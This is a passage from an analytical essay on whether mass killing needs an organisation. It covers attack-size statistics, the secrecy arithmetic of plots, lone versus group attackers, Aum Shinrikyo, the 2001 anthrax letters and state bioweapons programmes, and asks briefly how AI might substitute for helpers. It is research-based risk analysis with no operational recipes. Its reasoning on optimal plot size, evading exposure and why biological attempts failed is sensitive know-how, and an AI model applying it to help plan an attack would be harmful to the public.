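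| Attack | Who counts | People | Deaths per perpetrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | The hijackers who flew the planes | 4 | About 750 |
| September 11 | All the hijackers | 19 | About 160 |
| September 11 | Everyone who trained in the camps | 10,000–20,000 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Hiroshima | The crew of the *Enola Gay* | 12 | About 5,800–11,700 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Workers on the Manhattan Project | 130,000 | About 0.8–3 |

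Counting every trainee in Afghanistan is comparable to counting all 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs. Nearly all the trainees knew nothing about the plot, and most people on the project, who included construction workers and clerks, did not know what they were making. The 130,000 figure is roughly the number at the project's peak. Many people came and went, so a count of everyone who ever worked there would be several times higher, and the ratio even lower.

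Even with an agreed rule for counting, the ratio is an average, and an average can be a very bad guide to the difference that one person makes. Let D(n) be the number of deaths when n people take part. Then:

average = D(n) / n

marginal effect of the last person = D(n) − D(n − 1)

Suppose a weapon takes exactly 100,000 people to build and use, and kills 100,000 people. With 99,999 participants, there is no weapon and nobody dies. With 100,000, the average is one death per participant, but the last person to join adds 100,000 deaths, and anyone who joins after that adds none. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about what would happen if somebody, or something, supplied the last missing piece of work.

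Real projects have some slack, so their thresholds are less sharp. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience in late 1944, and the work went on without him. On September 11, three of the planes had five hijackers each and the fourth had four. The passengers on the fourth plane fought back, and it crashed in a Pennsylvania field before reaching its target. A fifth hijacker might have made no difference or might have led to many more deaths, but there is no reason to think he would have added 150, roughly the average per hijacker.

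Kelly's comparison also mixes up making a weapon with using one. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, nearly 11,000 for every member of the *Enola Gay*'s crew. It needed that many because nobody had built an atomic bomb before and because producing the materials required enormous factories. Once the factories existed, the next bomb took much less additional work, but dropping it took the same number of men. The September 11 hijackers didn't have to make their weapons. Aircraft companies had built the planes, airlines had fuelled them and flight schools had taught some of the hijackers to fly.

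A low ratio for the bomb is therefore a reasonable measure of how hard it was to create the first ones, but not of how dangerous 12 people with a finished bomb are. In Kelly's defence, the 12 men could never have obtained the bomb without the other 130,000, which is a large part of why no private person has ever used a nuclear weapon. But finished bombs now stay out of private hands because governments guard them, and this would protect us equally well if the bombs had taken only a thousand people to build.

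### Why the record is not a ceiling

The highest death toll from a single attacker so far depends on how many people have attempted attacks, what they were trying to do and what means they had. More attempts will tend to produce a new record even if nothing else changes, just as the worst flood in 200 years of records is usually worse than the worst in 50.

In the database of terrorist attacks that the statisticians Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used, the September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749 people. The next deadliest, a set of coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. The September 11 attack therefore killed at least five times as many people as any earlier attack in the database, so the record before it was far below the limit of what terrorists could do.

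How surprising such a jump is depends on the distribution of attack sizes. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of attacks worldwide since 1968, including 9,101 that killed at least one person. Those attacks killed an average of 4.35 people. The deadliest killed more than 600 times the average, whereas nobody is even twice the average human height. They calculated that if Americans' heights followed the same sort of distribution as the attacks, nearly 60,000 people would be at least as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

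A distribution with this property has a heavy tail. The tail that Clauset and colleagues found was close to a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls by a constant factor each time their size grows by a constant factor:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here x is the number of deaths, p(x) is how common attacks of that size are, and α is the exponent, which sets how quickly large attacks become rare. For attacks with 12 or more deaths, they estimated α at about 2.4. To find how common attacks of *at least* a certain size are, one adds up all the sizes above it, which lowers the exponent by one:

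P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1))

In a power law with an exponent rounded to 2.5, attacks at least ten times larger are about 30 times rarer (10^1.5). Out of 1,000 attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 32 would be expected to kill at least 100, and one to kill at least 1,000. The chance that any of them kills at least 10,000 would be about 3 per cent. The expected number of attacks does not suddenly drop to zero at any size. The deadliest eighth of attacks would account for half of the deaths, so large attacks matter more than their rarity suggests.

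The exponent seems to depend on the weapon. Clauset and colleagues estimated it separately for several types, this time counting the injured as well as the dead, and got about 2.6 for knives, 2.5 for explosives and 1.9 for fire. An attack at least ten times larger would then be about 40 times rarer with knives but only 8 times rarer with fire. Their estimate of 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons is very unreliable because it is based on just 19 attacks, one of which had an inflated casualty count.

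### The odds of another September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether September 11 was a fluke. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York so that it could not influence the answer. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed. They fitted a curve to the large attacks in the sample and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more people. They repeated the sampling, fitting and calculation 10,000 times and averaged the results, because a few very large attacks can shift the curve a lot.

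With the power law, the chance that any given deadly attack would be that large came out at about 0.000027, or one in 37,000. Over the whole period, the probability of at least one was then:

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

The data were not enough to establish that the tail follows a power law. Two other curves, whose tails eventually fall off faster, fitted about as well and gave probabilities of 11 and 19 per cent. Letting the method choose where the tail begins, instead of fixing it at 10 deaths, raised the power-law estimate to 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 67. Clauset and Woodard give the overall range as 11 to 35 per cent. September 11 was therefore unlikely in advance, but not nearly unlikely enough to treat as a freak event.

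They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another one as large as September 11 was between 19 and 46 per cent, depending on the curve used. At 400 attacks a year, it was between 4 and 12 per cent. No single attack in that decade killed as many people, at least under the database's rule that an event is one target in one city on one day. Islamic State came closest when it murdered well over a thousand Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in 2014. A decade without such an attack is roughly what one would expect from most of these forecasts, so it hardly tests them.

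Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some other statisticians questioned how to model such rare events, and whether attacks are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard admit that it would be foolish to believe they are in any strong sense, because technology changes, governments respond and one attack can inspire another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" (2014)* objects that the same estimate can sound ominous or harmless. A chance of 11 to 35 per cent over 40 years seems alarming, but it amounts to around one in 100,000 on any particular day. Both ways of putting it can mislead people who are trying to predict a rare event from history alone.

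The most serious problem with using these numbers to think about AI is that they assume an unchanging distribution. If a new technology changes who can carry out which attacks, a curve fitted to data from 1968 to 2007 no longer describes the risk. The curve still shows that a past record is a bad estimate of the limit, even when the distribution stays the same.

### Lone attackers in data about groups

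None of this shows that a lone attacker could kill thousands. Clauset and Woodard's method does not distinguish attacks by who carried them out, and organisations were behind both September 11 and the Sinjar bombings. Clauset and colleagues argue that large attacks need no different explanation from small ones, since the same curve fits both. But a curve can be smooth even when different kinds of attackers produce different parts of it. For example, people acting alone with knives may carry out many of the small attacks and none of the large ones.

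Some signs point to such a mixture. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, notes that the power law held within each type of weapon and for both richer and poorer countries, but not within each region or each tactic. But Clauset and Woodard cite earlier work in which the pattern seemed not to depend on how many members an organisation had. Extending that finding to a lone attacker would be a considerable leap.

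The data cover only political violence, so they also leave out most of the deadliest lone attackers. The Daegu arsonist and the Germanwings co-pilot had no political aim, and investigators never found a clear motive for the Las Vegas shooting.

Even with perfect records of who carried out each attack, there would be too few very deadly lone attacks to show whether there is a limit on how many people a lone attacker can kill. About 1,100 of the attacks that Clauset and Woodard studied killed at least 10 people. Suppose, for illustration, that lone actors carried out one in twenty of these, or 55, and that their attacks followed the same power law, with an exponent of 2.5 and no upper limit. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people would be 1,000 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, so the expected number by lone actors would be 0.055. The chance of seeing no such attack in 40 years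 would be about 95 per cent.

If lone actors could never kill more than 500 people in an attack, the chance of seeing no lone attack that killed a thousand would be 100 per cent. The chance is almost as high without that limit, so the absence of such attacks should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the limit exists. Even if lone actors had carried out half of the 1,100 attacks, the chance without a limit would still be 58 per cent.

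Some means of attack limit how many people can be killed. An airliner holds a few hundred people, and a gunman can shoot only until the police arrive or the crowd gets away. These limits apply whether the attacker is alone or has an organisation behind him, but they do not apply to weapons that work differently.

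## What working with others costs an attacker

An attacker who recruits helpers gains their labour, and often their money and skills. A group can also divide the work, while a person acting alone has to do everything himself, including the tasks he is bad at. Heger, Jung and Wong (2012), in *Organizing for Resistance*, argue that terrorist groups with a clear hierarchy tend to carry out deadlier attacks, partly because their members can specialise and partly because everyone knows who gives the orders.

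But each helper may inform on the group, send a message that the police intercept, steal from the group, or lose his nerve. These risks are small for a government that kills its own citizens, because it employs the police, but they can be enough to stop a private plotter.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose that each person who knows about a plot, including the original plotter, has a probability p of exposing it, and that these risks are independent. With n people:

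probability that the plot stays secret = (1 − p)^n

| Risk per person | 1 person | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | Almost 0 |

If each member of a plot independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with a hundred members would almost certainly be exposed.

Helpers can be worth the risk if they make the attack much bigger. If harm were proportional to the number of attackers, n, and each had an independent probability p of exposing the plot, the expected harm would be proportional to n(1 − p)^n, which is highest when n is about 1/p. The most harmful group would then have about 100 people if p were 1 per cent, 20 at 5 per cent, and 5 at 20 per cent. Real attacks don't follow this simple rule, and some are impossible below a certain number of people. But the example shows why a state that is good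 at catching plotters should expect smaller groups and more people acting alone.

The weakest assumption is that each member's chance of exposing the plot is independent of the others'. The police watch some plots more closely than others, and this affects all of a plot's members at once. Suppose that half of all plots face no risk because nobody is looking, while in the other half each member has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot. The average risk is still 5 per cent per person, but a plot with a hundred members has about a 50 per cent chance of staying secret, instead of the 0.6 per cent it would have if the risks were independent.

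Members also differ in the risk they pose to a plot. The first recruit may be a brother or an old friend, while the twentieth is more likely to be a stranger or an informer. The two men who killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025 were father and son. Treating the son as one more 5 per cent risk would probably overstate the danger he posed to the plot.

Exposure doesn't always stop an attack, either. Thousands of people took part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. If each had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it would have had almost no chance of staying secret. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of it more than a year earlier, but officials thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. The formula helps explain why larger plots are riskier for plotters, but it is a poor way to estimate how much riskier they are.

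### Why terrorists keep receipts

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma*, studies a problem that terrorist groups face even if nobody informs on them. Their leaders have to delegate work to people whose aims may differ from their own. An operative might waste money, or kill people whose deaths turn supporters against the group. To prevent this, leaders need reports, accounts and regular contact, all of which create evidence that the police can find.

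Marone (2014), reviewing the book, explains that this creates two trade-offs. A group gives up some security to ensure its members spend money efficiently, and some more to control whom they attack. The trade-offs are harsher when members disagree with their leaders, when the group needs to be selective in its violence, when operatives are unsure which attacks would help the cause, and when the government is pressuring the group.

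*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes a letter from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, scolds an explosives expert over his travel expenses. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the difference. He had also failed to give the accountant his voucher.

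Shapiro and Siegel offer three reasons why even a secret organisation might be wise to write this down. When an attack fails, leaders often can't tell whether the operative was lazy or unlucky, so they need a record of how he did before. They can't simply replace him, because few people are willing to become terrorists and every new recruit is a security risk. And since leaders are often killed or captured, a group that relies on their memories will forget who misbehaved.

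Those records can do a lot of damage. In November 1986, French police seized a large cache of ETA documents at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of raids. When the French captured one of the Basque separatist group's top leaders the following year, he was carrying a chart of its structure.

To find out how common such problems are, Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. In 57, the writer described significant problems caused by members wanting different things. In 65, the group had at least three levels of authority, and in 25, it monitored its members in ways that could have helped the authorities. These counts may be too low, because former members have reasons to play down infighting and may leave out bookkeeping that few readers would find interesting. But people who survive and publish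 a memoir aren't a random sample of terrorists, and very few of the writers were Islamists.

Northern Ireland is an awkward case for the theory. Between 1976 and 1979, the Provisional IRA reorganised its military operations into cells and set up an internal security squad. According to Marone, Shapiro accepts that this made the group more secure and more efficient without much loss of control, but replies that such innovations seem to be rare. Marone reasonably asks him to say more about what they are. If a better way of organising can ease the trade-off, we can't assume from past cases that it must always be as harsh.

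### People who refuse

Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium that a plot meets more resistance when it needs more helpers. This is another disadvantage of working with others, because a plot can fail when too few people agree to join, even if all its members are loyal.

Refusals also make a plot harder to keep secret, because a person who refuses may already know about it. Suppose that half of the people a plotter approaches refuse, so he has to approach about 40 to recruit 20. If each recruit has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot and each person who refused has a 20 per cent chance, the refusals reduce the probability that it stays secret from 36 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A careful recruiter would approach only people who already seemed sympathetic, but he would then have fewer candidates and might not find the skills he needs.

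The amount of resistance depends on the society, though, and Kelly treats it as more universal than it is. Shapiro's research review, *Terrorist Decision-Making*, describes work on Iraq in which insurgents' success depends on whether civilians share information with the government. It also discusses a study by Eli Berman and David Laitin, who found that religious groups that provide services to their members are deadlier and more often succeed against high-value targets. They argue that these members have more to lose by informing because they rely on one another for help.

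Kelly's argument therefore works best in a society where most people are horrified by the plot and trust the police enough to call them. Where people support the attackers, or fear them more than they fear the government, the same number of helpers may put up very little resistance.

### Are groups deadlier than lone attackers?

Attack data might show whether the benefits of having helpers outweigh the risks. In *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2015), the political scientist Brian Phillips compared attacks by groups and lone actors in fifteen developed countries from 1970 to 2010. He took the group attacks from the Global Terrorism Database and the lone attacks from a list compiled by the researcher Ramón Spaaij. In a 2016 summary for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, he reports that the average group attack killed almost one person and the typical lone attack was about half as deadly.

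War on the Rocks, a national security site, gives Spaaij's own averages as 0.62 deaths per lone attack and 1.6 per terrorist attack of any kind. The gap is wider here, and including the 77 deaths in Norway in 2011 would not have closed it. But these averages depend heavily on how many minor attacks a database includes, since most terrorist attacks kill nobody.

After Phillips accounted for other explanations, groups were usually much deadlier than lone actors in most of the countries, but the United States was the exception, with lone actors usually deadlier. He thinks the main reason is that American authorities are unusually good at disrupting groups. They monitor communications extensively, and the FBI can follow a group across state lines, whereas Europe has no equivalent federal police.

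This explanation fits the theory well, but the evidence for it is indirect. Phillips also found that American lone actors kill more people than lone actors elsewhere, which surveillance of groups can't explain. He suggests this may be because high-capacity weapons are easier to get in the United States, or because shootings inspire imitators. American groups can get the same weapons, so guns alone don't explain why those groups aren't even deadlier. But with only one exceptional country, it is hard to separate the effect of the police from everything else that is unusual about the United States.

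Turner, Chermak and Freilich tried to make the comparison fairer in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*. Many terrorists don't intend to kill anyone, so the researchers looked only at 230 fatal incidents in the US Extremist Crime Database. They compared lone actors with members of formal groups, members of informal groups, and people who acted together without belonging to any clear group.

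For each death that lone actors caused, members of formal and informal groups caused just over 0.6, and people in the loosest category caused 0.4. With the injured included, the figures fell to about 0.3 and just over 0.2. The researchers still found lone actors deadlier after leaving out September 11, the Oklahoma City bombing, or both, but they call most of the differences in deaths marginal. The evidence that lone attackers hurt more people is stronger than the evidence that they kill more.

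Their adjustments also make the result harder to interpret. They controlled for the type of weapon and the number of attackers, but better weapons and more attackers are two of the main things a group can provide. Their ratios therefore don't measure how the death toll would change if a lone actor joined a group and gained those advantages.

Comparing deaths per attack can also hide how many people a group uses. Schuurman and Carthy (2023) cite figures for the United States up to 2015 in which lone actors were 6 per cent of terrorists but carried out 25 per cent of the attacks, about five times as many per person as other terrorists. Even if the average group attack were twice as deadly, groups would still kill fewer people per member.

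Among groups, larger ones do seem to kill more people. In *The Nature of the Beast*, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) compared how many people different organisations killed, using a statistical model for counts and data from the Terrorism Knowledge Base. Size, ideology, control of territory and links to other groups helped to predict the number killed, but state sponsorship, the group's age and its home country's characteristics did not.

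Shapiro doubts the finding about size. Hardly anyone knows how many members a secret group has, and analysts may assume that a group which attacks often must be large. Attacks can also help a group grow, and growth leads to more attacks, according to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012), a study of attacks from 1968 to 2008. A big organisation may therefore kill more people in total because it attacks more often, even if each attack is no deadlier than a small group's.

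### The plots that never become attacks

A more basic problem with all these studies of lethality is that they leave out most of the plots that the police stop. Suppose there are 100 lone plots and 100 group plots. The police stop 30 of the lone plots, and each of the other 70 kills two people. They stop 90 of the group plots, and each of the other 10 kills ten people. In a database of attacks, groups look five times as deadly per attack. But the lone plots killed 140 people and the group plots killed 100, so the average lone plot was deadlier.

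The omission matters for Phillips's explanation too. Good policing should make group attacks rarer, but it lowers the average toll of the remaining attacks only if the police stop ambitious plots more often than simple ones, or if groups respond by attempting simpler attacks. Both are plausible, but a study of completed attacks can't show whether either happened.

According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, lone actors carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the previous five years, and were three times as likely as groups to carry out an attack successfully. This is roughly what one would expect if each additional person makes a plot more likely to be exposed, but the true advantage may be smaller. When someone planning an attack alone gives up, usually nobody finds out and the failure never enters the data, whereas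 a plot abandoned by a group is more likely to be recorded because several people could talk about it.

Acting alone does not guarantee secrecy. Turner and colleagues note that many lone actors tell family, friends or even strangers their plans. By the institute's count, authorities in Western countries foiled 97 per cent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, and 68 per cent of those involving only adults. Those figures include groups, but they suggest that many lone plotters face a risk of exposure far above 5 per cent.

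### Where groups do most of their killing

The countries in Phillips's study are among the hardest places to run a terrorist group, and most terrorism happens elsewhere. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 158,987 deaths from terrorism between 2007 and 2025, 98 per cent of them in countries involved in a conflict at the time. Attacks in those countries killed an average of 2.2 people, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. Four organisations, including Islamic State and al-Shabaab, were responsible for 70 per cent of the deaths in 2025.

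For 2025 alone, the institute again says that 98 per cent of terrorism deaths were in countries at conflict. Its separate counts for wars and minor conflicts seem to add up to only about 92 per cent of that year's 5,582 deaths, but that would still leave just 8 per cent or so in countries without a conflict.

The pattern partly reflects how the institute defines conflict. It counts a country as in conflict if fighting there causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and the groups doing the fighting often commit the terrorism too. The 98 per cent figure therefore doesn't prove that weak policing causes terrorism, but it is what one would expect if large organisations are most useful to attackers where the state can't easily arrest their members.

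The state that matters most may be the one where attackers prepare, rather than the one where the victims live. Hamas killed 1,150 people on October 7, by the institute's count, in Israel, which has formidable security services, but it had prepared in Gaza, which it governed. Al-Qaeda trained recruits in Afghanistan under the Taliban's protection. In the institute's data, 41 per cent of terrorist attacks happen within 50 kilometres of an international border, which attackers can cross more easily than the soldiers pursuing them. But Shapiro cites research showing that groups become more vulnerable when a foreign sponsor shelters them, perhaps because the sponsor can betray them.

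An organisation therefore helps an attacker a great deal if he controls territory or has a government's protection, and much less if he has to hide from a competent police force. A would-be mass killer who has to hide must either keep his group small or risk being caught. A tool could spare him that choice if it gave him a group's abilities without adding people who might expose him. Kempkey and colleagues think that AI already provides some of those abilities for planning, but not for the physical work of an attack.

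The earlier formula gives a rough sense of what such a tool could change. At a risk of 5 per cent per person, 20 people have a 36 per cent chance of keeping their plot secret, so on average they achieve the work of about seven people. One person with a tool that fully replaced the other 19 would still do the work of 20 but run only a single 5 per cent risk, and so would achieve the work of 19 on average. The company running the tool would have to stop about 62 per cent of such users to bring that average back down to seven.

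## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons outside states

Keeping a plot small protects it from informers, but a few people with guns can't kill thousands who are free to run away. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons might let a small group kill that many, because they reach people where they already are. The attackers don't need anyone to keep a register, guard a ghetto or search the woods. In March 1988, Iraq killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja by dropping chemical weapons from aircraft, without rounding them up first.

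Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are the main test of the claim that mass violence needs an organisation, because an attacker who has such a weapon doesn't need an organisation to find and hold his victims. A defender of the claim has to argue that the attacker still needs an organisation to make or obtain the weapon. That is plausible, since governments built all the large arsenals, but few people outside governments have seriously tried. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts only two known cases in which anyone outside a state tried to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. A cult with thousands of members was responsible for one and, if the FBI is right, one man was responsible for the other.

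### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in several other countries. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion.

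Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in 2018. Richard Danzig had been US Secretary of the Navy, and Bleek worked on the early stages of the project.

The cult turned to biological weapons in 1990, after it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. That year, members used trucks to spray what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. The cult had tested the liquid on mice and seen no effects. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice the attacks.

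In autumn 1990, police arrested three of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders for land fraud. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its facilities. It resumed its weapons work in 1992, this time with anthrax. When members released the product from the roof of a building in a residential area, neighbours complained about the smell. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack. As far as anyone knows, the anthrax programme made nobody ill, not even the cult members who accidentally inhaled the product.

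Bleek thinks both attempts most likely failed because Aum never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He thinks that even with dangerous strains, Aum would probably have failed later, because it was bad at nearly every remaining step.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme was more successful than its biological one. The cult first used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 1994, when it tried to kill the leader of a rival sect. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the equipment failed and contaminated the attackers. Three months later, the cult killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. On March 20, 1995, it released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13. Zanders puts the number injured in the subway attack at more than 5,500. A lower count is just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 needed hospital treatment.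 Two more victims died years later, bringing the death toll for both cities to 22.

Aum expected a police raid that week and prepared the subway attack in a hurry. With more time, it might well have killed more people.

### Why it failed at biology

Danzig's main explanation is tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria," he said when the report came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought a properly trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was well educated but had studied viruses rather than bacteria. The cult also failed to recruit Russian weapons scientists, who had the right experience.

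The same evidence fits at least two other explanations. One is bad management. The leaders of the weapons programmes exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and the group carried on after a failed test on mice, a problem that laboratory skill wouldn't have solved. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical efforts, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Several members, for example, visited an archive in Serbia to look for Nikola Tesla's notes on earthquake machines.

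The other explanation is secrecy. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it feared that investigators would trace an attack to it. Danzig's team calls the Japanese police "remarkably lax", but occasional police action, some of it over unrelated crimes, made the cult shelve its programmes several times.

How much AI would have helped Aum depends on why the cult fell short. Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could potentially do what used to take teams of experts. If Aum mainly lacked advice, a patient expert adviser would have helped it a lot. If it lacked hands-on skill, the adviser would have helped less, and laboratory trials with novices are the way to find out how much less. If the problem was Asahara, advice might have made no difference, since he already had people who could have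 told him the truth and he gave them reasons not to. Aum had all three problems at once, so we can't tell from this one case which mattered most.

### Why both sides cite the case

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes that a biological weapon that causes mass casualties must be much harder to make than alarmed commentators had claimed, because Aum could not make one despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. In Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same cult. He argues that "being hard and being impossible are a long way apart" and that Aum came close several times.

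Rosenau and Bucci can both be right, because Rosenau is discussing how likely a group is to succeed and Bucci is discussing whether success requires a state. Aum's chemical attacks settle Bucci's question, since a private group made a nerve agent and killed people with it. But Aum was still a rich organisation, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that an organisation is necessary. It also killed 22 people, far short of thousands. The man who set fire to the Daegu subway, acting without an organisation, killed nearly nine times as many.

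It is harder to say how large an organisation the attacks needed. Bleek reports that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. Most of the 10,000 members contributed nothing to the programme except perhaps money. A much smaller group with its own funds might therefore have managed the same attacks, so Aum's total membership is a poor guide to the minimum size needed.

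The cult's persistence is the more worrying part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious attempt has a 5 per cent chance of killing thousands. Then the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

This treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the chances of a group that keeps making the same mistake. Aum did learn something, however, because it moved from biology, where it was failing, to chemistry. Asahara thought the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Danzig and colleagues, quoted by CNAS (2011), the think tank that published their report, compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

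Al-Qaeda's attempt was smaller. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes its anthrax project in Afghanistan as "mildly serious", poorly carried out and without results. Aum and al-Qaeda failed at biological weapons every time they tried, although a single scientist may have succeeded.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who turned out to be uninvolved, and the government later paid him a $5.8 million settlement. Investigators then focused on Bruce Ivins, who had spent most of his career working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department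 closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

The case against Ivins is circumstantial. The FBI traced the anthrax to a flask in his care, found that he had worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out, and thought he wanted to save a struggling vaccine programme. But more than a hundred people had access to material from the flask, and the FBI had to rule out the others by ordinary detective work. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Government Accountability Office criticised the FBI's genetic and statistical methods in 2014. Several of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have produced the material in their laboratory without anyone noticing.

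A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed his medical records and found the circumstantial case persuasive. It seems more likely than not that the FBI was right, but no court tested the evidence, and the bureau had earlier been confident about the wrong man.

Which scientist sent the letters matters less for the necessity claim. The letters contained a strain that laboratories keep for research, so the sender very probably had access to such a laboratory or knew someone who did. The small number of deaths is also poor evidence of what the sender could have done. The letters either named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, which would be strange if the sender wanted to kill as many people as possible.

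### Does an insider count as an individual?

If Ivins carried out the attack, he was a lone actor in the sense that he planned it by himself, took orders from nobody and had no accomplice. But he could not have done it without the resources of a laboratory. The Army had given him decades of practice, the bacteria, the equipment and a good reason to be in the building at night. A strict definition of "lone actor" would exclude him for having that much material help, even though none of the people who provided it knew what he was doing with it.

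This supports the necessity claim, because the killing used an organisation's resources, but it gives very little comfort. The claim was reassuring because of Kevin Kelly's argument that a plotter needs helpers, and that helpers object. An insider needs an organisation's resources but not its consent. The Germanwings co-pilot likewise needed an airline to provide the aircraft and the passengers, and nobody at the airline had a chance to refuse.

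The main protections against insiders are that there are few of them, that employers check them, and that colleagues may notice something odd. These protections help, but unevenly. After 2001, the American government tightened the checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens, but it also funded much more research on those pathogens, which gave more people access to them.

The letters show that one trained person can overcome the technical barriers that defeated Aum, but not that an untrained person can. Ivins had an advantage over Endo because he had spent his working life handling the organism, not because he was more intelligent, and Endo had far more money.

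### What states found difficult

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even governments with money and staff had difficulty developing biological weapons. She also argues that the usual way of judging a programme, by counting its scientists, equipment and budget, overestimates what it can do.

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for about sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people at the programme's height. It produced weapons that would have worked, and an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. But according to Ouagrham-Gormley, the programme achieved much less than one would expect for the money. Managers kept institutes apart to preserve secrecy, so scientists could not learn from colleagues elsewhere who had solved the same problem. Production plants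 often could not reproduce research teams' results from written instructions until experienced people came to work alongside the plants' staff.

Iraq had a smaller programme with inexperienced staff. Its leaders wanted quick results, and scientists who feared them had reason to hide problems, much as Asahara's followers did. By the end of 1990, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The weapons were crude, and nobody knows how well they would have worked because Iraq never used them.

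Her explanation also implies that terrorist groups should do worse than governments. Skills of this kind belong to teams and depend on people staying in their jobs, talking to one another and admitting mistakes. Secrecy makes all of that harder, and a terrorist group is more secretive than a government ministry and usually less stable. Jacob Shapiro's dilemma applies here too, except that secrecy reduces the group's competence as well as its control over its members.

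In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found something similar with nuclear weapons. They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that judgement learned on the job was essential to weapons design. They point out that many later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though the people running them knew a bomb was possible.

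A fairly strong objection to applying this evidence to terrorists is that their weapons don't have to meet a military standard. Armies want weapons that they can store for years, load onto a missile and rely on in battle. A group that wants to kill people once, at a time of its own choosing, can accept a much worse product. The Soviet record is therefore somewhat better evidence of how hard it is to meet a military standard than of how hard it is to commit one atrocity. But low standards don't guarantee success, since Aum's were about as low as possible and it still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

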